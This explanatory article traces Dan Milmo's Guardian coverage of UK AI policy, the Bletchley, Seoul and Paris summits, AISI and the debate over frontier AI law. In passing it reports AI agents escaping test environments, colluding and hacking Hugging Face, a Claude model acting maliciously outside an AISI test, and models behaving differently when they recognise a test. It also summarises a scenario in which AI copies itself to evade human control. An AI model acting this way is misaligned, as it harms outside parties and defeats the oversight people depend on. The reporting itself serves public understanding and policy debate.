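# Dan Milmo's Guardian reporting on UK AI policy and the AI safety summits

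## Dan Milmo's job and the UK debate on AI before the first summit

Dan Milmo is the global technology editor of the Guardian, a British newspaper. Since 2023 he has reported on how the UK and other governments and AI companies have tried to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He has covered the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AISI (the UK government body that tests advanced AI models), AI companies' safety promises, and the argument over whether Britain needs a law on AI.

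He joined the paper in 2000. In a first-person biography on London Tech Week's *Dan Milmo* page, which accompanied his appearance at the conference in June 2025, he lists industrial editor, media business editor and deputy business editor among his earlier posts, so he came to AI mainly through business reporting. The organisers headed the page "Technology Business Editor", but Milmo's own text and a directory entry, Live Forever Club's *Dan Milmo*, both give his title as global technology editor. He was also once transport correspondent and took up his present job in September 2021, though Live Forever Club is the only source for these two details.

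AI safety is a modest part of the job. A journalists' directory that compiles its entries from public sources lists, on a page also titled *Dan Milmo*, 22 Guardian articles from June and July 2026, with a short summary of each. Six deal mainly with bans on social media for under-16s, above all the UK's. Others cover:

- the jailing of two young hackers for a 2024 attack on Transport for London that cost the organisation £39m;
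- a 19% rise in the combined carbon emissions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which came mostly from building data centres;
- the money due to Bloomsbury, publisher of Harry Potter, from a $1.5bn copyright settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic.

Only two of the 22 are mainly about the dangers of the most capable AI models. One reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited the release of its GPT 5.6 models at the US government's request. The other reports OpenAI's disclosure that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The sample covers only two months, and the UK government announced its social media ban in the first, so the mix of topics in a summit year may have been quite different.

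Milmo is not the only Guardian journalist covering AI. In August 2023, the paper gave Hibaq Farah a reporting job that included AI (Ahmed, 2023, *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*). A month later, it hired Blake Montgomery as US technology editor (Roush, 2023, *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor*). When another publication writes that "the Guardian reported" something about AI, that is weak evidence about Milmo's work unless his byline is also given.

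### News, analysis and opinion

In a news report, the writer sets out what happened and who said what, and attributes judgements to other people. In an analysis, the reporter interprets events, for instance by explaining why a minister acted now or what is likely to follow. An opinion columnist argues for their own view. Judging by the headlines in the *Dan Milmo* directory, Milmo writes mostly news, with some explanation and analysis. "Hackers who accessed London transport network jailed" is plainly news, while a headline that begins "Tech firms are losing the public" suggests analysis.

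The distinction matters in AI coverage because so much of it consists of people's warnings. The directory's summary of the Hugging Face story mentions that Greg Casar, a US congressman, called for mandatory independent testing of AI systems. This shows Casar's view but not Milmo's. Similarly, if a reporter accurately quotes a scientist who says AI could wipe out humanity, the report is true even if the scientist is wrong.

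Quotation is not neutral either, since a reporter decides whom to call and which remark goes in the first paragraph. News researchers call this framing, which means making some aspects of a subject more prominent than others and so influencing how readers understand it. A reporter can frame a story without holding any view on the subject, because a prediction of catastrophe is usually more newsworthy than a lack of concern. Editors, rather than reporters, often write the headline, the most prominent part of the story.

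This account of Milmo's articles relies on descriptions in other publications, not on the articles themselves. Those descriptions can establish that he reported a fact, quoted a person or broke a story. They are a poor guide to his tone, how he ordered his material, how much space he gave people who think the risks are exaggerated, or whether the text under an alarming headline was also alarming. The selection is probably biased too, because other writers tend to cite articles for a striking quotation or a new disclosure and skip routine ones. The cited articles may well contain more warnings than his work as a whole.

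### The white paper of March 2023

The UK policy that Milmo inherited as a subject dates from 29 March 2023, when ministers presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. It was a white paper, a formal statement of policy of the kind that often comes before a new law. In this case ministers did not intend to legislate at first. They set out five principles:

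- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable;
- people should be able to find out when AI is in use and, as far as the risk warrants, how it reaches its decisions;
- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights;
- it should be clear who answers for a system;
- people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision made with AI.

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, with the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, covering finance. They would have no legal duty to do so at first. The UK government expected to add a duty to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but would drop that plan if the voluntary approach worked.

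Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop is not very dangerous, but a similar one that helps to diagnose patients might be. Rules for all chatbots would treat the two alike, whereas a health regulator and a consumer regulator can each set rules that fit the use. Ministers also decided against creating a new AI regulator, arguing that it would cause confusion and conflict with the existing ones.

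This works less well for a system that has no single purpose. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write software, summarise documents or answer legal questions, and other companies build products on top of them. The UK government accepted that such models were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it, but it concluded that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on them. It suggested that it might later monitor the computing power that companies use to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

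The white paper also briefly mentions existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as people surviving but permanently losing any say over what happens to them. In a passage on risk assessment, the UK government gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (roughly, AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger. Its remedy was to have a central government team monitor the danger.

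Critics in Parliament thought all this was too weak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who expected "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and no regulation of AI development at all where no regulator existed. The Conservative MP Damian Collins wanted companies to have to show that their systems were safe, so that the burden would not fall only on users to prove they had been harmed. The UK government's white paper recorded that some regulators doubted they had the legal powers to apply the principles.

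### Two open letters

Collins was drawing on an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Quebec institute Mila, signed it on 29 March, the day the white paper came out, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signatories called on AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments should impose a halt. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

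The Future of Life Institute soon clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause did not mean a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The demand still conflicted directly with the white paper, because the pause concerned the development of models rather than their use. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the letter's signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who was working for the UK government on AI within months.

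The second letter was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. It named no policy, gave no probability and did not describe how extinction would come about. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its brevity probably also helps to explain who signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed.

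Phrases like "AI experts warn" obscure an important difference between the two letters. A chief executive could sign the second without agreeing to pause anything.

Press releases about the second letter also made stronger claims than the letter itself. The signed sentence names AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but doesn't compare the size of the two dangers. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which does compare them. A week later, the UK government wrote in a press release that experts had warned that AI might "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons", which extends the comparison to the manner of the harm. Even a reporter who quoted either press release accurately would have passed on a stronger claim than the one Hinton and Bengio signed.

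### From Downing Street to a summit

Between the two letters, on 24 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Existential risk had been one example in a passage on risk assessment in March, and was now on the agenda of a prime minister's meeting. Proposals for dealing with it had changed much less. The statement refers to voluntary measures the companies were considering and possible routes for international cooperation, and presents the white paper as the government's answer on regulation. The companies also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100m of public money and later became AISI.

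Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, on a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said the summit would "consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems", and discuss coordinated international action to reduce them. The announcement also promoted trade. It put the AI sector's contribution to the UK economy at £3.7bn and its workforce at 50,000, and it welcomed a decision by the US technology company Palantir to make Britain its European headquarters for AI. It quoted only Sunak and technology company executives, none of whom dissented.

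Two early reports framed the announcement differently. The Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023) opened by describing an effort to limit the technology's "potential doomsday risks" while harnessing its potential. The press release doesn't use the word "doomsday", although its passage about endangering humanity gives the word some support. The Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) stayed close to the official wording and attributed it to the British government. Both accounts are defensible, but the first would lead readers to expect a meeting about the end of the world, while the second might lead them to expect one about technical standards.

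The UK government soon defined the "frontier systems" mentioned in the press release. Its discussion paper for the summit described frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced models at the time. A model can therefore drop out of the category within a year as newer ones surpass it. In October 2023, according to the government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the category consisted mainly of very large neural networks built on the transformer, the design that underlies ChatGPT.

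The term "frontier AI" was tied to a policy argument. Supporters of "frontier AI regulation", as Ritchie and colleagues describe it, reasoned that only a few companies could afford the computing power to build the most capable models. A government could therefore regulate those companies, where it expected the most severe dangers, and leave the rest alone. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power and direct attention towards speculative threats. The proposal also differed from the white paper, in which the government had declined to regulate models as such, because it would regulate a few models and little else.

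Sunak did not adopt it. That June, he told an audience he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and his government turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, in charge. But it proposed no new law. In the ten weeks between the white paper and the summit announcement, the government went from calling action on these models premature to inviting other countries to discuss their dangers, while its domestic policy barely changed. In September, ministers confirmed in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the summit would be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 countries and the EU would agree the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

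## Reporting on the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

Milmo began covering the summit before it opened, reporting in late October 2023 on a short paper in which 24 researchers called for urgent government action on AI. Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, were the first two authors. The others included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and four academics at Chinese universities.

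### The experts' paper

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) explained how AI might cause a catastrophe, which the signatories of the May statement had not done. Companies were trying to build systems that plan and act for themselves, and nobody knew how to align such a system reliably with complex human values. A developer in a hurry might therefore build one with an unintended goal. It could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid human intervention. People could also lose control even if no machine schemed against them. A company or an army that pays people to check an AI system's decisions may lose out to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to drop the checks. Bengio and his colleagues thought an irreversible loss of control could kill huge numbers of people, or even cause human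 extinction.

They were a good deal more specific about remedies than the governments at Bletchley would be. They wanted:

- regulators to require companies to register models and report incidents, and to monitor the use of supercomputers;
- regulators to have access to advanced systems before release, to test them for dangerous abilities;
- developers of frontier AI to be legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented;
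- governments to be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable future systems;
- large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Under the proposals, developers would be liable for only some of the harms their models caused, and would need licences for future systems that might, for instance, evade human control, but not for the chatbots of 2023.

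Headlines tend to omit conditions of this kind. On 24 October, the day the paper came out, The Next Web ran the headline *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023). In the paper, that sentence begins "Without sufficient caution", and omitting those words made a conditional warning unconditional.

Sunak had already decided against new laws for the time being. Shortly before the summit, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, he said at the Royal Society that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Bengio and his co-authors had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that because the newest models were so unpredictable, governments needed technically expert bodies with the authority to act quickly.

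### What the governments signed

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine participating countries, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Governments had held much of their earlier discussion of AI in those three groups.

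The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories began with the benefits of AI, then acknowledged "significant risks" from systems already in use in housing, employment, health and justice. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues that needed attention, and called all of these issues "critically important". They turned to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph. They thought it could do harm mainly through deliberate misuse or by failing to act as its developers and users intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because, they said, nobody fully understood what the models could do.

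The Declaration contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and does not oblige any country to change its laws. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" AI developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They accepted that national policies might differ, and agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which is the language of Britain's own white paper. The UK signed, and a week later its government left AI regulation out of the programme of bills in the King's Speech. The Commons science committee was among those who criticised the omission.

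### "Catastrophic" in the headline and in the text

Kiran Stacey and Milmo reported on the Declaration in the Guardian the same day, under the headline "UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger". They also reported that the US government was setting up its own AI safety institute.

The headline is fair, but only just. These governments did sign, the quoted word does come from the text, and a danger is something that may not happen. But "catastrophic" appears only once in the Declaration, in a sentence that says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The signatories thus treated catastrophe as the upper end of a range and as a possible result of a small class of systems, whereas the headline applies the word to AI in general. They did not mention extinction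 or existential risk. The headline leaves out their call for urgent action on bias and privacy.

Other writers went further by adding the words "to humanity". According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the signatories all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (Radanliev and Santos, 2023), an academic preprint mainly about privacy, used the same words. The addition matters because a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would be a catastrophe without threatening humanity as a whole. The similar wording suggests a common source, which may be Stacey and Milmo's report, but that is a guess because Radanliev and Santos cite nothing for their account of the summit.

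The second joint article, with Milmo's name first, reported what participants had said. Its headline opened with the quotation "It's not clear we can control it", probably from Elon Musk. Radanliev and Santos attribute a nearly identical remark to him, about a future AI "far smarter than the smartest human". The article's web address contains the words "Elon Musk calls AI one of the biggest threats to humanity", perhaps from an earlier headline. Milmo and Stacey also covered Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, among others.

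Musk spoke for one camp at the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described the arguments there in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that fear of extinction dominated some of the discussions, but that Meta had sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to make a much more optimistic case. Martin placed himself between the camps, somewhat nearer to the optimists. The official summary of the discussions was also less alarming than the headline. In the passages that CSIS quotes, current systems are "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". This doesn't contradict Musk, who was talking about future machines. But a reader who took "it" in the headline to mean the AI of 2023 would have believed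 the opposite of what the summary recorded.

### Whether the summit succeeded

After the summit, Milmo wrote a round-up of experts' reactions and a newsletter in which he judged the event a success, though many people disagreed.

More than 100 signatories objected to the guest list in an open letter calling for the summit to include the voices of communities, civil society and workers. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, the Financial Times covered it first, and the letter's arguments then appeared in much of the summit coverage. Frank wrote that most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library instead. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke at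 the summit, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute attended, and the civil society groups inside issued a joint statement. Martin estimated that only a little over 100 people took part, so inviting companies and governments left fewer places for trade unions and patients' groups.

The guest list mattered partly because it affected the agenda. Many of the excluded groups worked on harms AI was already causing, and thought a summit about frontier AI would draw attention away from those harms.

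Another complaint was the lack of binding rules. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told the trade publication ITPro that the Declaration would have no "real impact on how AI is regulated". She argued in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that governments were doing the substantial work elsewhere. The EU was already preparing its AI Act, and on 30 October the G7 had published a code of conduct and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI. Biden's order contained the toughest new requirement of that week, which was that US developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

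In Britain, the Labour Party made a similar point against Sunak. Peter Kyle, then its shadow technology minister, called for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. Ritchie and colleagues report that he mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that "could end our way of life" but would not hurry to regulate. Kyle identified a real tension in Sunak's position, because if Sunak believed his warnings, he needed a better reason for delay than fear of writing a bad law.

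Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, defended it before MPs on 8 November. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that simply putting AI safety on the international agenda would probably have satisfied the organisers that summer. He then listed four further results:

- the Declaration, the first shared statement on frontier AI and its risks, with both the US and China among the signatories;
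- an agreement to produce a scientific report under Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report;
- a deal with leading AI companies on testing their models;
- two more summits.

Clifford was judging his own work, but he was open about the compromise involved. He said the organisers had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level", and he described finding common ground with China as "a huge step forward". The vagueness that critics complained about and the Chinese signature that defenders boasted about are closely connected, since a stricter text would probably have had fewer signatures.

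The testing deal supports this reading. Clifford argued that companies could not test properly for the worst dangers because they lacked governments' secret knowledge of biological and cyber threats. He also expected commercial pressure to cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious competitor then. Under the deal, companies would work with governments to test their next models before release. It was the summit's most practical outcome, and China had no part in it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

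Press reports had left some confusion about this, and Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, asked whether China had refused to sign. Clifford denied any disagreement. He explained that on the second day China had joined a meeting of ministers about the scientific report, while Sunak chaired a separate session on testing for "like-minded countries only". Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and Western ones had none in China, and the testing depended on long-standing security cooperation.

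Martin's defence is the more persuasive, because he conceded so much. He found the Declaration and the testing deal "relatively thin on detail", and thought Sunak's public interview with Musk on the second evening was silly. But he argued that the word "summit" had raised false expectations of a binding treaty, when the event was a conference. Nobody had offered to hold a better one, so the realistic alternative was no event at all. He compared it with the early internet, whose designers never had such a conversation about how people might abuse it.

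That seems right about the summit, but it does not address Kyle's point. A conference can succeed as a conference while its host government puts off legislation at home. Milmo's favourable verdict is easy to defend by Martin's standard, but much harder if the test is whether any company had to change anything the following week.

### Bylines and later citations

Milmo's verdict on the summit was not the Guardian's. Connected by Data's digest of summit coverage lists the "It's not clear we can control it" article and several other Guardian pieces, all without bylines. Among them are two columns that Milmo did not write. One has a headline that begins "Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth", and the other described the summit as slick but alarming on closer inspection. Someone citing the digest could attribute any of these views to "the Guardian".

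A later citation of Milmo by name is no better a guide to his views. Guo (2024), in *Unmasking the Shadows of AI*, an essay from University College London about deception by language models, wrote that the summit's impact "remains elusive in terms of specific actionable measures". Guo cited six news items for this, including "Milmo, 2023", which the reference list identifies as a 5 November article headlined "Elon Musk Unveils Grok, an AI Chatbot with a 'rebellious Streak'". Milmo may have mentioned the summit in it, since Musk had just been there, but it is an odd choice of evidence from a reporter who had covered the summit itself and thought it a success. Two of the other five items, a history of AI by the Guardian's Ian Sample and an Independent report on Sunak's warnings about extinction, came out in October, before the summit, so they could not have reported its results.

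## Reporting on later summits, company promises and UK regulation, 2024 to 2026

Companies and governments made a deal on testing AI models at Bletchley. Less than six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given AISI the early access to their models that they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In May, Britain and South Korea held the second summit, partly online and partly in Seoul, where companies made a broader set of promises.

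### Seoul and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each said it would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks from its frontier models and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the model's risks below the threshold. The companies were to have their thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. The commitments are not legally binding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that is "not yet enacted".

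Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. One of these was the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although China had not taken part in the Bletchley testing deal. By 7 February 2025 the UK government had added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

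Each company sets its own threshold, which is an obvious weakness. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Guardian it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, pointed out that nobody had mentioned consequences for breaking a promise. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* includes both remarks. It credits the Guardian for Bennett's but doesn't name a reporter, so it isn't evidence that Milmo covered Seoul.

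By February 2025, many of the companies had published the frameworks they had promised, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, though none of them presented its framework at the Paris summit. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the company measured a model's risks properly, or would really shelve a profitable product that exceeded its risk limits. There is still no authoritative count for 2026 of how many companies have complied. In Britain no public body had the power to make one, and a committee of MPs listed the lack of independent verification among the gaps in UK policy that November.

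Governments also went a little further in Seoul than at Bletchley. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), ministers recognised that a frontier model might become able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Bengio and his co-authors had warned of this risk seven months earlier.

### The safety report and the Paris refusal

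The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley, came out shortly before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. More than a hundred people contributed to the report, which surveys the evidence on what AI can do and what risks follow. Milmo wrote a guide to it in January. Other publications have little reason to cite a guide like this when they can cite the report, so it is much harder to trace than his news stories.

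Bengio was constantly present at the Paris side events, but the leaders at the main summit mostly wanted to discuss investment. France had renamed the summit the AI Action Summit, invited more than 1,000 people and announced over €109bn of investment in AI. Laura Caroli wrote in her CSIS account that AI safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents.

On 11 February, Milmo and his colleague Eleni Courea reported that the US and the UK had refused to sign the closing declaration, a non-binding pledge to make AI sustainable and keep it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia signed.

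The two governments had different reasons. A British spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, JD Vance, the US vice-president, attacked "excessive regulation" and warned against working with authoritarian governments.

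Some people did not believe the British explanation. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly for its article *AI Action Summit* that the UK might simply be trying to stay in favour with Donald Trump and American investors. A UK government source denied this to the Guardian. The official reason isn't absurd, because the Future of Life Institute, which is not an ally of Vance, had urged countries not to sign a text it considered too vague. But Britain had deliberately kept the Bletchley Declaration vague to win signatures, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

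Milmo and Courea's story was widely repeated without their names. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* took news of the refusal and the British spokesperson's words from the Guardian. eWeek credited the Guardian for news of the refusal, a quotation from Downing Street and an account of Vance's speech. Computer Weekly reported the same basic facts without citing the Guardian, and Caroli found the British explanation in the Financial Times, so the Guardian is not the only source for the story.

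Reports differ on the number of signatories, though none includes the US or UK, which refused to sign. Silicon UK and eWeek both gave 60, so the Guardian probably did too. Computer Weekly wrote of 61 countries, CSIS counted "61 countries and regional blocs", and some counts are as low as 58. The most likely explanation is that only some counts included blocs such as the EU, and that one or two late signatures changed the total.

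Some European officials were so disappointed with the Paris summit that they considered asking for the summits to end. They told CSIS they would rather rely on bodies that already had a mandate, such as a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The series still continued, in New Delhi in February 2026. It is unclear whether Milmo covered that meeting, because the journalists' directory lists nothing he wrote before June 2026.

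### What AISI can do

Days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. AISI, which had grown out of Sunak's taskforce in 2023, kept its basic job of testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and checking whether their safeguards against misuse work. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026).

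AISI sees models before release only because companies let it. Narayan told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access", including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. Narayan meant to reassure MPs, but ministers would not have needed weeks of talks if the government had a right to that access. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents or get its way when it disagrees with a company about safety.

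Testing AI models carries its own risks. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model acted maliciously against a real software project outside the test. AISI found that no harm had resulted and published an account that October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they misbehaved less but more often said that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

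### Two of Milmo's stories from mid-2026

A story Milmo wrote in June 2026, headlined "OpenAI staggers AI model release after Trump administration request", helps explain Washington's role in AISI's access. Lawfare, a US legal publication, confirms the event in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Earlier in June, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were back on 1 July. If Washington can decide who gets a new American model and when, a British agreement with the company that built it may not be enough to secure AISI's access.

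In July, Milmo reported on an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, under the headline "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals". Later accounts confirm that OpenAI's agents attacked the company, but indicate that more than one agent was involved. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, described several agents that had communicated and collaborated before the attack. It also noted that Anthropic's agents had hacked companies from supposedly secure test environments.

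The UN scientific panel that European officials had preferred to more summits devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face attack. According to Wright's (2026) Gizmodo article, *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, the panel concluded that agents given a seemingly harmless task can form dangerous goals of their own while doing it and try to hide what they have done. Ministers in Seoul had treated such behaviour as a future possibility.

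The last words of Milmo's headline, "OpenAI reveals", point to a gap in British law, because no general rule requires an AI company to report such an incident to the government. The government may therefore learn of one late, as happened in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached one of the country's health data portals in June and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

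### From binding rules to a global compact

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who had mocked Sunak for inaction, became technology secretary. By December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill.

The government did move against particular uses of AI, much as the 2023 white paper had proposed, and Milmo's recent work covers this part of UK regulation most. Judging by the journalists' directory, his articles in June and July 2026 covered limits on romantic chatbots for under-18s and plans to make AI developers guard against tools that create sexual images of children. He also reported that financial regulators would supervise four large cloud computing companies, including Amazon Web Services, and that some officials and lawmakers wanted similar scrutiny for certain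 AI firms.

Pressure for a law on frontier AI grew that autumn, after reports of AI agents attacking government websites and after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

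Narayan was less open-minded at Labour's party conference. Breese (2026) reported for openDemocracy, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that he argued copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that is not a ban. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would fail, because most of the models that worry ministers come from the United States and China, and people in Britain can use models trained abroad.

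In his October statement, Narayan said ministers were considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could help with AI loss-of-control risks too, for instance by requiring organisations to report near misses. He also promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

Two parliamentary committees wanted much more. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties in proportion to risk. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, which had also been the Conservative position in March 2023. Byrne's committee published its own report two days before that reply. It identified ten gaps, among them that the government has:

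- no legal power to demand access to a model;
- no system of mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's release;
- insufficient controls on how companies use models internally before releasing them.

The Hugging Face attackers came from inside a test environment, so a law that applied only once a company put a product on sale would not have covered them.

On 29 November, AISI's leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. They wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Self (2026), in *Burnham* for Politics.co.uk, quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. They were therefore openly arguing for acting early, on incomplete evidence.

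Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, including the words about uncertainty, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the official version of his remarks, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", meaning AI systems that could build themselves without human control. According to Constantin (2026), *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, he put it more strongly in the room, telling MPs "We're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that causes significant harm.

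A similar thing happened with the cyberattack that had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham first told MPs that the signs indicated AI tools had been used, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming" it. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Downing Street's written wording did not go as far as confirming it, and that nobody had explained what AI had done in the attack.

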